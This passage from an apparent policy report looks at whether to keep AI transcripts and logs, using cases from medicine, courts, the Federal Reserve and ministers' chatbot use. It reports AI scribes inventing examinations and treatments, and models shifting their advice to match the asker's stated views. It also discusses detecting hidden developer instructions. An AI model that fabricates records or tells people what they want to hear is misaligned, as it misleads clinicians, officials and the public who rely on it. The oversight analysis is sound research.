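The liability argument for deletion is less certain than the insurer suggests. In 2026 Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, although such suits take a long time to surface. Deletion also doesn't protect a clinic from a complaint that it should never have made the recording. Patients who sued Sutter Health, a hospital group, in April 2026 allege that it recorded them without informed consent. The case is at an early stage, according to HealthExec's *How to use ambient AI in healthcare*.

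### The case for keeping it

Goodman and Morgan mainly argue that nobody can measure an AI scribe's accuracy without something to compare its notes with. They believe most or all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of lawsuits, though they infer this from conversations with colleagues because hospitals don't publish their policies. Some scribe companies keep de-identified transcripts to develop products, so the vendor knows more than the hospital about how the tool performs on the hospital's own patients.

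They also want transcripts for research. With enough transcripts, researchers could study whether doctors who interrupt more make more diagnostic errors, or whether people with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis. To reduce the risk of keeping transcripts, they suggest permanently anonymizing them, restricting some to quality improvement, or passing laws that temporarily keep them out of malpractice suits.

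*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows that transcripts can reveal errors in medical notes. The researchers ran 142 consultations, many using actors or scripted scenarios, through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts. AI models flagged possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one real failure. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In another consultation, notes recorded a treatment as given although the doctor had explicitly retracted it.

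No clinician had edited these notes, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors reach patients' files. The scribes also had no access to patient records. Access would have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding invented names and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

For anyone who reviews logs, the more useful finding is that the error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues took a fifth of the notes and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. An agency that keeps full transcripts could therefore greatly change the error rate it reports by choosing a different standard. It should write down what counts as an error before anyone opens the log, and use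 the same definition every year.

### A patient who asked for the recording

In 2026 Gail Renee Raphael asked a court in Washington State for the recording of her video appointment at The Vancouver Clinic. She and her doctor had discussed failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. The clinic's DAX system had recorded the conversation to draft the note.

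Washington law gives patients a right to their recorded health information, except material compiled solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. On 7 August the trial court ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that helping a doctor prepare a written record is an administrative purpose, so the clinic could withhold the recording. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports the decision for the American Medical Association (AMA), which had filed a brief supporting the winning side. In the brief, the AMA compared the recording to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgement.

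A doctor's handwritten notes contain only what she chose to write down from the conversation, whereas a recording includes what she left out, so the comparison between the two is weaker than it sounds. Raphael may have asked for the recording because she wanted the words spoken as her doctor withdrew.

A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a patient's right to request records. The AMA also wanted such material kept out of litigation, but a malpractice court could still order a clinic to produce a recording it had refused to give the patient. The exception also depends on the word "solely", so it would be harder to claim if doctors began consulting old transcripts when deciding on treatment. HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, raises a similar problem because it lets patients obtain the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. McDermott's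 *All about AI scribes* advises that a recording or transcript may count as such a record, depending on how the provider uses it. The law firm adds that if a busy doctor puts off writing the note, the recording could become the record by default.

Once staff start using a raw log for other purposes, an organisation should expect to lose the argument that it keeps the log for only one limited purpose.

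### What happened when patients could read the notes

Long before scribes arrived, hospitals began putting signed visit notes online for patients, a practice called open notes. This tested how much doctors' candour depends on who can read their notes. US federal rules have required the practice since April 2021.

Ralston, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Clinician Attitudes Toward Sharing Visit Notes*, surveyed clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a large health system, two weeks before it opened its notes to patients in 2014 and again in 2018. Of the 187 clinicians whose answers they compared, 65% were concerned beforehand that they would be less candid in their notes, and 52% said afterwards that they had been less candid. Yet the share who thought open notes were a good idea rose from 29% to 71%.

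Approval probably rose because the practical fears were exaggerated. Before the change, 71% expected to spend significantly more time on patients' questions outside visits, but only 16% later reported doing so. The fear about candour was much more accurate. An agency that surveys staff a year after introducing a log could find that most approve of it, and wrongly conclude that they still write as freely as before.

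By the second survey, patients were opening only about one note in ten each month. This is some of the best available evidence on a record that people seldom read, and it suggests that a low chance of being read does not restore candour. But the reader was the patient the note described, who might take offence at a remark about weight or drinking. People may worry less about an unknown auditor.

The fall from 65% to 52% is not a reliable measure of change, because the survey asked about degrees of concern the first time and for a yes or no the second. It also had no comparison group and excluded mental health clinicians, who might have had most to hold back. "Less candid" could mean anything from hiding a suspicion of cancer to leaving out a rude adjective. The more specific answers help a little: 55% had changed how they wrote about mental health, and 27% how they wrote about cancer or the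 possibility of it. A quarter thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians.

In *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?*, Rahimian, Warner and colleagues (2021) analysed 143,888 notes and letters by 60 cancer and blood specialists at a Boston hospital, written before and after it opened its notes to patients in November 2013. Progress notes, which doctors write at follow-up visits, became nearly 8% longer. The section on assessment and plan grew by about 11%, and the reading level fell slightly, from grade 11.50 to 11.33. First-visit notes and letters to other doctors showed no significant change in length.

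These results rule out one crude form of chilling, in which doctors write less because they have a new reader. They don't contradict the survey, because neither length nor readability measures candour. A doctor can add two sentences explaining the treatment plan and remove the one admitting that she doubts it will work. Rahimian and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect an intention to withhold information. The study also had no comparison hospital, so some of the added length may have had other causes.

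An agency that tracks the length of prompts after introducing a log would also fail to measure candour, because that requires knowing what the writer thought but left out. In medicine, scribe transcripts could partly provide this, since a researcher could count the doubts a doctor spoke aloud and check whether they appear in the note. However, being recorded may have changed what the doctor was willing to say.

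### Separate protection for therapy notes and safety reports

US law gives extra protection to two kinds of candid writing, but only if people keep them separate from the ordinary medical file.

Under HIPAA, psychotherapy notes are a therapist's own notes on what was said in a counselling session, stored separately from the rest of the patient's record. Patients have no right under HIPAA to see them, and the therapist needs the patient's written permission for most disclosures. Diagnosis, medication, test results, session times and the treatment plan don't count as psychotherapy notes. The therapist can therefore write down tentative ideas, such as a thought about the patient's marriage, separately from the factual record that insurers and other clinicians can use. These protections would not cover a person who confided the same thing to a consumer chatbot.

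It is unclear whether an AI transcript of a whole session would qualify as psychotherapy notes. SimplePractice has tried to reduce the risk by removing names, dates and contact details from the transcripts it keeps. Since June 2026 it has kept these transcripts by default for therapists who newly enable its AI note-taker, while existing users can opt in. The company uses the transcripts to improve its software. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reported that therapists objected over privacy and consent.

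SimplePractice maintains that a subpoena could not reach these transcripts because nobody can tell which belongs to whom. For the same reason, it can't delete a client's transcript on request, and nobody could use the transcripts to check whether a therapist's note misrepresented a particular session. Removing the link between records and people would likewise let an agency study patterns but not investigate an incident. The company also seems too confident that nobody can re-identify the transcripts. Its example of a cleaned transcript still describes a woman whose anxiety began when she moved into a new apartment, and Li's work on published interviews showed that such details can identify people even after their names are removed.

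Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospital staff can report errors and near misses to a certified patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally cannot obtain those reports. Many states similarly protect peer review, in which doctors assess a colleague's work. These protections don't cover the original medical record, and a hospital can't make it confidential by attaching a copy to a report. Lawyers can still find out what happened to the patient, but they usually can't get a nurse's frank account of why she thinks it happened.

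An agency could make the same division by keeping the AI log as factual evidence and letting staff explain mistakes in a separate, confidential review. It couldn't give that review the same legal protection, because the protection comes from a statute.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the recordings themselves to improve care. The audio would be deleted once someone had checked the transcript, and names in the transcript would then be replaced with codes. Reviewers outside the doctor's line of management would read a random sample of transcripts weighted towards risky cases, plus any case involving a predefined serious event. They would judge each decision by the guidelines in force that day, and could answer "insufficient information" when the doctor hadn't voiced their reasoning. Doctors could contest findings, and the results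 could not be used for discipline unless a formal process allowed it.

This policy proposal addresses the fear of surveillance in detail, but nobody has tested it at scale. Misrai and colleagues concede that doctors might start reciting whatever they expect an auditor to look for. They also warn that in Europe an employer's tool for evaluating clinicians would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. Software that an agency used to grade its officials from their AI logs could also count as high-risk.

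### What a signature leaves out

The signed note takes little storage, and a named person is accountable for it. It also lets the doctor think aloud without leaving every thought on file. Review before signing catches mistakes. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It adds that omissions are harder to catch.

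A reader of the signed note cannot tell which words came from the software. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month trial with 31 volunteer doctors at UC Davis Health. In the 960 notes with editing data, the doctors changed a median of 9% of the AI's words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some doctors changed under 2% on average and one changed 69%. An untouched note may have been good, since the doctors found no fault in about two-thirds of the 356 drafts they rated. It may also have gone unread, and the signature doesn't show which.

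Researchers learn more when a hospital keeps the AI drafts as well as the signed notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions in 200 edited notes. Most changes concerned clinical facts, with 40% of the edited passages involving tests, procedures or orders and 27% involving medication. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced the AI's wording, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, though the size of the shift differed between vendors.

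An overseer of AI advice would want to find this kind of tilt. Signed notes without their drafts would not reveal it, however many were reviewed, but no one had to listen to a patient to find it.

Edits to an AI-drafted note don't show why the clinician made them. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians. One complained that the AI turned "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. Both edits would count as added uncertainty, although only the first corrected the software. Only the transcript could show how sure the doctor had sounded during the visit.

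| Records kept | What an overseer can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | What the doctor took responsibility for | Which words the AI supplied, and which of its suggestions she deleted |
| Draft and signed note | What she changed and what she let stand | Whether either version matches the visit |
| Transcript, draft and signed note | Where the draft misstated the conversation or left something out | What she saw or thought but never said |

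At the example agency, the official's memo corresponds to the signed note in medicine. Suppose officials sign 200 memos about appeals in a month, and 110 recommend settling. The AI may have recommended settling in 140 of those cases, with officials rejecting its advice in 30. Or it may have recommended settling in only 80, with officials recommending it in 30 more against the AI's advice. The memos would be identical, even though the AI favored settling more often than the officials did in the first scenario and less often in the second. Recording the AI's recommendation with each memo would distinguish the two. It still wouldn't show whether an official who agreed with the AI had been persuaded by it or had already made up her mind.

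A signature is also a weaker check at the agency than in a clinic. The doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with her memory. An official who asks an AI to summarise forty case files may know only what is in the summary, so she can sign in good faith with no way to notice that the AI left out the option of hiring caseworkers. For that kind of work, the agency needs both her signature and the record of which documents the AI read.

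The agency could keep the AI's final recommendation and the signed memo for a long time and delete the official's prompts much sooner. Reviewers could still compare the recommendation with the memo, but most of what the official would hesitate to type would be gone. Because AI answers often repeat the question, including any doubts in it, the agency would have to store the recommended option and its stated reasons in a separate field instead of saving the whole answer.

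## Protecting deliberation in courts, central banks and government

Judges already work under something like the rule that would suit the example agency's memos, which is to keep the signed product on file but not the thinking behind it. A court hears argument in public, publishes its reasons and lets the loser appeal. In return, outsiders can't read the judge's drafts and notes or listen to conversations in chambers. Central banks and governments have made different trade-offs, and some governments have recently had to decide what to do when a minister thinks aloud to a chatbot.

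### A judge's notes in Massachusetts

In December 2010 a Massachusetts district attorney complained to the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct that a judge was biased against the prosecution. The complaint listed 24 categories of decisions, with examples going back to 1993. The commission's special counsel demanded the judge's notes, notebooks, diaries and other written recollections of the cases. He argued that bias is notoriously hard to prove, so he needed to see how the judge reached decisions.

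The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2012) threw out that part of the subpoena and formally recognised a judicial deliberative privilege. The privilege is absolute, so an investigator can't overcome it by showing a strong need for the material. It covers a judge's thinking when deciding a case, whether or not the judge wrote it down, and confidential exchanges with other judges and court staff about particular cases.

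The judicial deliberation privilege is also narrow. *Section 527. Judicial deliberation privilege* (2025), part of the Massachusetts Court System's guide to evidence, still allows investigators to ask whether anyone subjected the judge to improper "extraneous influences", whether one side of a case contacted the judge privately, and about events unrelated to deliberation. The guide cites a 2022 case in which the privilege covered a conversation between a judge and a courtroom clerk that the court had accidentally recorded and transcribed. Recording a conversation therefore doesn't cancel the protection, which matters for any system that logs by default.

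The court thought investigators could manage without the notes because Massachusetts courtrooms and transcripts are open, and appeal judges can review the decisions. Earlier discipline cases had relied on what judges said and did in the open. One case listed 29 instances of misconduct by the same judge. In another, a judge told an assistant clerk that he had set unusually high bail because of how the defendants' ethnic group voted. He said this after a hearing, so it presumably fell outside the deliberation. If a judge typed the same thing into a chatbot while drafting the bail order, the privilege might well protect it.

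### Whether the privilege should cover an AI system

The 2012 opinion predates chatbots, so the best guide is whether each of its reasons still holds when the judge is talking to software.

One reason to protect judges' deliberations is to keep judgments final. Courts have long refused to overturn a judgment on evidence of what the judge was thinking, partly because people remember their reasoning badly years later. That concern about memory is weak for an AI log, which software writes at the time. But few judgments would be safe if losing parties could search a judge's records for a stray bad thought, whether in an AI chat or a diary.

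The argument from candour applies almost unchanged to AI logs. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide by a Louisiana appeal judge, suggests asking an AI system for the strongest argument supporting the trial court's ruling and then telling it to take the opposite position. This is a sensible way to test a case, but a hostile lawyer could present the log as evidence that the judge was searching for a convenient conclusion.

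Independence is also a reason to protect deliberation, since judges should decide without fear of displeasing anyone. An AI log may threaten independence more than a notebook does, because a vendor or the court's technology department can hold a copy.

The protection for exchanges with staff fits AI models much less well. A judge's law clerk is a known person who works for the court. If someone suspects that a litigant improperly influenced the clerk, an investigator can ask the clerk, because the privilege has an exception for outside influence. An investigator can ask a model the same question, but the model may be unable to say accurately what shaped its answers. Its developer would be a better witness. The developer wrote the standing instructions and chose the training data, and neither is part of any judge's deliberation, so the privilege gives no obvious reason to withhold them. The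 model is easier to examine than the clerk in one respect, because an investigator with the replay fields can run it again with a detail changed.

A clerk also works for one judge at a time, which limits the damage a biased clerk can do. An AI system may advise thousands of judges, and appeals would be a poor defence against a slight bias in its advice. The Massachusetts court explains that appeal judges defer to trial judges on discretionary matters, asking only whether a conscientious judge could honestly have reached the same result. If an AI system led judges to detain 55% of a certain kind of defendant instead of 50%, every one of those decisions could fall within the range that appeal judges accept.

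Watching a judge's conduct over time wouldn't help much either. Detecting a shift of that size after a change of model would take about 1,568 decisions from before the change and as many from after it. A judge who makes 20 such decisions a month would need six and a half years on each side of the change. Forty judges using the same system would make enough in about two months on each side, but their decisions could be combined only if somebody knew which system and version each judge had used.

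The case for protecting a judge's prompts is strong, but it gives little support for hiding which tool the judge used. A court could treat the prompts as privileged while recording the product, model version, date and type of task for every case. If those records showed a suspicious pattern, investigators could examine the model and its developer under the exception for extraneous influences. A hidden instruction planted by a developer is more like a private approach from a litigant than a clerk's advice. An accidental bias is harder to fit under that exception because nobody was trying to influence the case, and a court might reasonably refuse to read the exception that broadly.

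### What judges use and what they have to record

Judges are already using these systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 US federal judges, randomly sampled from a study population of 1,738. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%.

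With 112 replies, the figure for regular use has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. That doesn't account for the judges who ignored the email, who may be more or less likely to be regular users than those who answered. Only six appeal judges took part, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeal courts.

The judges used specialist legal research products more than general chatbots, which is probably good for accuracy but also suggests that a few vendors could have wide influence. The bias to worry about in a research tool is omission, because a judge has no reason to suspect that a line of cases is missing from the results.

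Rules on AI use vary a lot between judges' chambers. About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged the people working for them to use AI, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. A judge may not know what a clerk typed into an AI tool, and the clerk may be unsure whether to mention using one.

California has gone further than most in writing rules for AI in its courts, though they require little record-keeping. A proposal published with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025) would make any court that doesn't ban generative AI adopt a policy for staff, and for judges' work outside deciding cases. People covered by the policy would have to disclose AI use if the final version of something given to the public consists entirely of AI output. When deciding cases, judges "should consider" disclosure. The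 required provisions cover confidentiality, discrimination, accuracy and bias, and none requires courts to log prompts.

A disclosure rule limited to entirely AI-generated work will rarely apply, since changing one sentence avoids it. Six commenters wanted a ban on using AI to decide cases or draft opinions. The task force behind the proposal replied that judicial ethics rules probably already stop judges from delegating their decisions, and that a broad ban would cover ordinary research tools and even grammar checkers. This is a fair objection to a ban, but a weaker one to keeping a record of AI use, because a court can note which tool a judge used without deciding whether the use was acceptable.

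Schlegel's guide comes closer to providing a useful record, although it is one judge's practice and has no official standing. The judge first reads the case and works out a direction without AI, then asks the AI system for a neutral summary, and requests a draft only after settling on a position. Chambers staff record the system's errors and compare AI-assisted rulings with traditionally drafted ones each month. If judges also saved a short, dated note of their provisional view before opening the AI system, the court could later check whether their views tend to move in the same direction after using it. The Massachusetts privilege would clearly cover these notes, so judges would have to agree to contribute them, perhaps only as a count.

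### The tapes the Federal Reserve kept

The best evidence on how a permanent record affects deliberation comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that staff had typed up every tape before reusing it and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

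The episode is unusually relevant to logging because it isolates the effects of retention and disclosure. Members had already been taped for years, and the taping itself didn't change. The only change was in how long they expected their words to be kept and who they expected to read them.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) follows the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery and compares the four years before it with the four years after. It separately analyses each meeting's economic review, in which members present prepared views of the economy, and its policy discussion, in which they respond to the chairman's proposal and to each other. The table gives the average change per member.

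| Measure | Economic review | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (borderline) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (not significant) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, the average member went from asking about 1.4 questions a meeting to about 1.0. Members also spoke for longer and interrupted less, which suggests they were reading from prepared remarks.

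These averages can't be pinned entirely on the transcripts. After 1993 the Fed began lightly editing them, which may have removed short interjections. The economy changed too, and so did fashions in economics. Hansen and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that only worry about reputation should produce. A newcomer has more to prove than a veteran, so publication should change the newcomer's behaviour more. Their model is

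*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *η*·*E*ᵢₜ + *φ*·(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y* is a measure of how member *i* spoke at meeting *t*, such as the number of questions. The term *α* is that member's usual level, and *δ* captures anything that affected the whole committee at that meeting, such as a recession or a new editing policy. *E* is the member's years of experience in the Fed, *T* is 1 after November 1993 and 0 before, and *ε* is what the model doesn't explain. The main coefficient, *φ*, measures whether the link between experience and behaviour changed once members expected publication. If newcomers cut their questions more than veterans did, *φ* is positive.

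To measure content as well as counts, the researchers used a topic model, which is software that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each statement belongs to each group. They could then measure how many subjects a member covered and how closely the member's language resembled dissent.

Newcomers changed in both good and bad ways. In the economic review, they cited more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, because people prepare more carefully when they expect scrutiny. In the policy discussion, the same newcomers showed conformity, which is a chilling effect. They interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

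To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues scored each member's influence by how far their choice of topics shaped what other members talked about, using a method based on Google's for ranking web pages. After publication, inexperienced members became more influential, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers argue that others would have had less reason to follow these members if they had merely become timid, and conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

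That is a reasonable inference from topics, but the influence score doesn't measure whether the committee set better interest rates. A newcomer with better statistics can set the agenda and still keep quiet about disagreeing with the chairman.

Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, interpret the same history much more pessimistically. The committee includes governors, who work in Washington, and presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013 and presidents cast 241, but presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013. Governors therefore went from about 5.5 dissents a year before 1994 to one every five years afterward, while presidents fell only from about 4.5 a year to 3.5. Calomiris and Mamaysky believe governors learned to settle embarrassing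 disagreements outside the meeting. They also cite Cannon (2015), which found that the tone of presidents' remarks still predicted the economy after 1993, while the link between governors' tone and the economy reversed.

The vanished dissents are striking but only indirect evidence about transcripts. Votes were already public before 1993, and the new policy applied to governors and presidents alike, so something else must explain why only governors stopped dissenting. A plausible explanation is that governors share a headquarters with the chairman, who used to visit each of them before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues accept that such conversations took place, and their results grew stronger when they limited their analysis to the presidents. Both readings may therefore be right about different people. Presidents may have prepared better because they had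 to speak in the meeting, while governors may have relied on being able to talk privately beforehand.

Officials improvise their conversations with AI, so these resemble the Fed's policy discussion more than its economic review. The Fed's experience suggests that logging would increase conformity more than discipline in what officials type, and that the benefits of discipline would more likely appear in the finished memo. A five-year delay was clearly too short to prevent either effect.

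### A minister's chatbot history

Freedom of information law lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds. In January 2025 someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, its secretary of state, who had said publicly that he used it. DSIT refused in its *Response* (2025) because of the cost. The history mixed personal and official conversations, and only the official ones counted as information the department held. Separating the two in OpenAI's data file would have cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work, the limit for such requests. The department suggested asking for a plain text copy of the official prompts and answers instead.

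A request in those words arrived the same day, and in March DSIT released the conversations to the magazine New Scientist. The magazine believed this was the first test anywhere of whether such laws apply to chatbots, according to Willison (2025) in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*. In seven questions, Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on and which had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion meant (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics simply.

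Most of this is harmless, but the question about small businesses bears on policy. ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested grants and training programmes. The date he asked would help show whether that answer affected what the department did next. But the release disclosed the text of the exchanges, which is the sensitive part, without the dates and model version that would have made it useful to an overseer. A separate official account and a readable table of dates would have avoided most of the problem.

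Other requests followed, but DSIT released no further conversations in reply to these five.

| What people asked DSIT for | Reply |
|---|---|
| Four other ministers' official use of ChatGPT and other generative AI | Held, but too burdensome to release |
| All its ministers' official ChatGPT conversations | Kyle's already published; the others had not used ChatGPT officially |
| Ministers' ChatGPT conversations through government email accounts, December 2024 to March 2025 | Not held |
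| UK ministers' chatbot records, with dates, times and metadata | Refused on cost |
| Department employees' chatbot records | Refused |

In its first refusal, DSIT called the request "vexatious", which in this law can mean only that answering would take far too much work. On the same day, it told somebody else that its other ministers hadn't used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Both replies could be accurate if the four ministers used a different product. An outsider can't tell whether they did, and neither reply gives even a count of conversations. DSIT also held nothing from ministers' government email accounts, so a search of those accounts for the period would have missed whatever ministers did elsewhere.

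### Replies that depend on the minister's word

Many public bodies answer that they hold no such records. The Scottish Government (2025) said it held none for its ministers because they had confirmed that they didn't use AI tools for government business. It gave the same answer about political advisers, for the same reason, in *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* (2025). The UK's Office for National Statistics replied in its *FOI reference* that the head of the statistics service did not use the three products named in the request. These answers may all be true, but at least the Scottish ones rely on what ministers and advisers said about their own AI use.

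A German case shows that disclosure can depend on what counts as use in an "official capacity". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for chatbot prompts by Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister. His ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent an hour or two a day with them, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a digital minister's thoughts matter to how his ministry is run.

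In the UK, ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) announced advice that is mostly about members of the public who use AI to write freedom of information requests. The advice, ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, also states that when staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the output are subject to freedom of information law. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it. Staff should move official material into the organisation's own records system and give it a retention period.

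This rule is clear, but it applies only to what the authority holds. Officials who use expiring chats, or products that store nothing, may leave nothing to find, so the rule gives officials a slight incentive to use less accountable tools. It also relies on someone choosing what to transfer.

The UK's Covid inquiry faced this problem with WhatsApp, which ministers and advisers used heavily during the pandemic. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid handing over messages it considered irrelevant, and lost, but the inquiry could still read only what people had kept. Nicola Sturgeon, who led the Scottish government during the pandemic, told the inquiry that she had deleted her messages and that anything important had gone into the official record. That may have been true, but nobody could check her judgement of what was important without the messages. An official who copies the useful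 parts of an AI chat into a file and lets the rest expire is asking for the same trust, as bankers did when they moved business to their own phones.

### Testing chatbots with officials' questions

Because real prompts are so hard to obtain, AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts that officials might use and varied one or two details at a time. The tests were small and exploratory. AlgorithmWatch used software to send many versions of each prompt to the models, and had other models and some human readers check the answers.

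In one test, a policy analyst asked a model to reply to two emails about AI regulation, one from a centre-left politician's office and one from a centre-right politician's. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The model wrote to the first that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the second that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the model more likely followed the opinions stated in the emails. The senders of the first email said they supported strong regulation, those of the second said they worried about the burden, and the analyst had asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. That explanation is hardly more reassuring for officials writing briefings, which usually mention what the minister thinks.

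In the other test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economics institute at a Swiss university and 0.58 when it named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the attribution to the foundation as implausible, which was reasonable because the attributions were part of the test. But the task was to rate the argument's strength, and a person might give extra weight to a case for nuclear power that had persuaded an opponent. AlgorithmWatch also found cases where similar changes had no such effect, and it doesn't estimate how common the reversals are.

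Metadata would not reveal any of this. An overseer would have to see that the prompt mentioned the minister's opinion, or run the same kind of test on invented prompts. A log could also settle suspicions that no one can currently check. AlgorithmWatch recalls that observers traced the US tariffs of April 2025 to a formula that several chatbots also produced when asked how to fix trade deficits, but it concedes that no one can prove a chatbot was the source.

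The group's guidelines, written by Helming and Marsh in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, call for a short written account instead of a full log when a chatbot could affect the goal, options, trade-offs or reasons in a piece of work. A named owner is responsible for how the team uses the chatbot, and a second person checks that use. The owner records what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and whether the team considered other ways of framing the issue. Before approving the work, the checker should see at least which prompts the owner used, what checks followed and what changed as a result. From time to time, the whole team reviews a sample of outputs and records.

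The owner is also supposed to try swap tests, which means asking the same question for a different audience or with the source's name removed. If several colleagues get similar advice from chatbots, they should treat the agreement as a shared influence, because it may be one opinion repeated.

Helming and Marsh illustrate the process with an invented official, Alex, who is writing a brief on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, Alex lists the groups affected and their interests and sends the list to a manager, who can later see what the chatbot added. Of the good ideas in the guidelines, this one takes the least effort. At the example agency, an official could note the options she already had in mind for the appeals backlog. If temporary caseworkers were on her list but missing from the memo, her manager could ask why.

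The weakness of these guidelines is that the person the chatbot may have influenced writes the account of its influence. She can report that she rejected its cost figures, but not that it left something out if she never noticed, and after a busy week she will probably make the process sound more orderly than it was. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or only creates paperwork, and nobody has yet tested the guidelines. They would work better if the agency could compare a few of the accounts with the conversations they describe.

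### Delay, seals and labels

Institutions can protect deliberation and keep some oversight by publishing the record after a delay, sealing it until there is a reason to open it, or disclosing that someone used AI but not what they typed.

| Arrangement | What an overseer could detect | What would escape | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release after five years | Invented facts, ignored options and patterns across officials, all of them late | Whether the model would give the same advice again, once the vendor has retired it | At the Fed, fewer questions and less dissent from newcomers |
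| Sealed content, opened for a stated reason | What happened in a disputed case, including outside influence | A gradual tilt that gives no one a reason to open the seal | Depends on whether people trust the seal |
| AI use disclosed without content | A shift in decisions after a change of model, across many users | What the AI advised, and whether it caused the decision | Little reason to censor a prompt, though some people may use AI less |

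Delayed release helps historians more than anyone trying to catch a misaligned system, because by the time the record appears, the agency will have acted on the advice for five years and probably replaced the model several times. Even then, an agency that handles benefit appeals couldn't publish the conversations without removing the claimants' details. A delay is more useful for material about the system itself, such as old standing instructions, which a vendor might not want competitors to read right away.

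Sealing the conversations allows much quicker detection, as long as they can be opened without a complaint. Software could tally the AI's recommendations in them each month and release only the totals.

The Fed's experience, however, shows why officials should be cautious about trusting a seal. Members spoke freely in the 1980s because they believed no record would survive, and their words became public because staff had kept a copy and a congressman was angry. The people who set up the original practice hadn't promised publication and couldn't have prevented it. An agency that wants its officials to trust a seal should delete most of the sealed records on a fixed date, because a future director, legislature or inquiry can't open records that no longer exist.

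Courts could most easily adopt a rule that discloses AI use but not the content of the conversations, since this does not expose the judge's thinking. A line in the case file naming the product, version, date and task would let someone compare decisions across hundreds of judges or caseworkers after each update. A label saying only "AI assisted" would be of little use. Like the rest of the log, the case-file line should go only to an auditor and stay out of staff appraisals. If the comparison shows a shift in decisions, the auditor then has a reason to request the sealed totals, and after that a small number of conversations.

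## Planning for privilege claims and compelled disclosure

A Massachusetts judge can refuse to show investigators her notes, but an official, a company director or a private person who types into an AI system has much less protection. In discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant documents. A party can also subpoena records from an outside company, and police can obtain a search warrant. The purpose of a log generally doesn't exempt it from these demands. If the example agency stores conversations to find out whether its AI system favours settling appeals, claimants who sue the agency can ask for those conversations.

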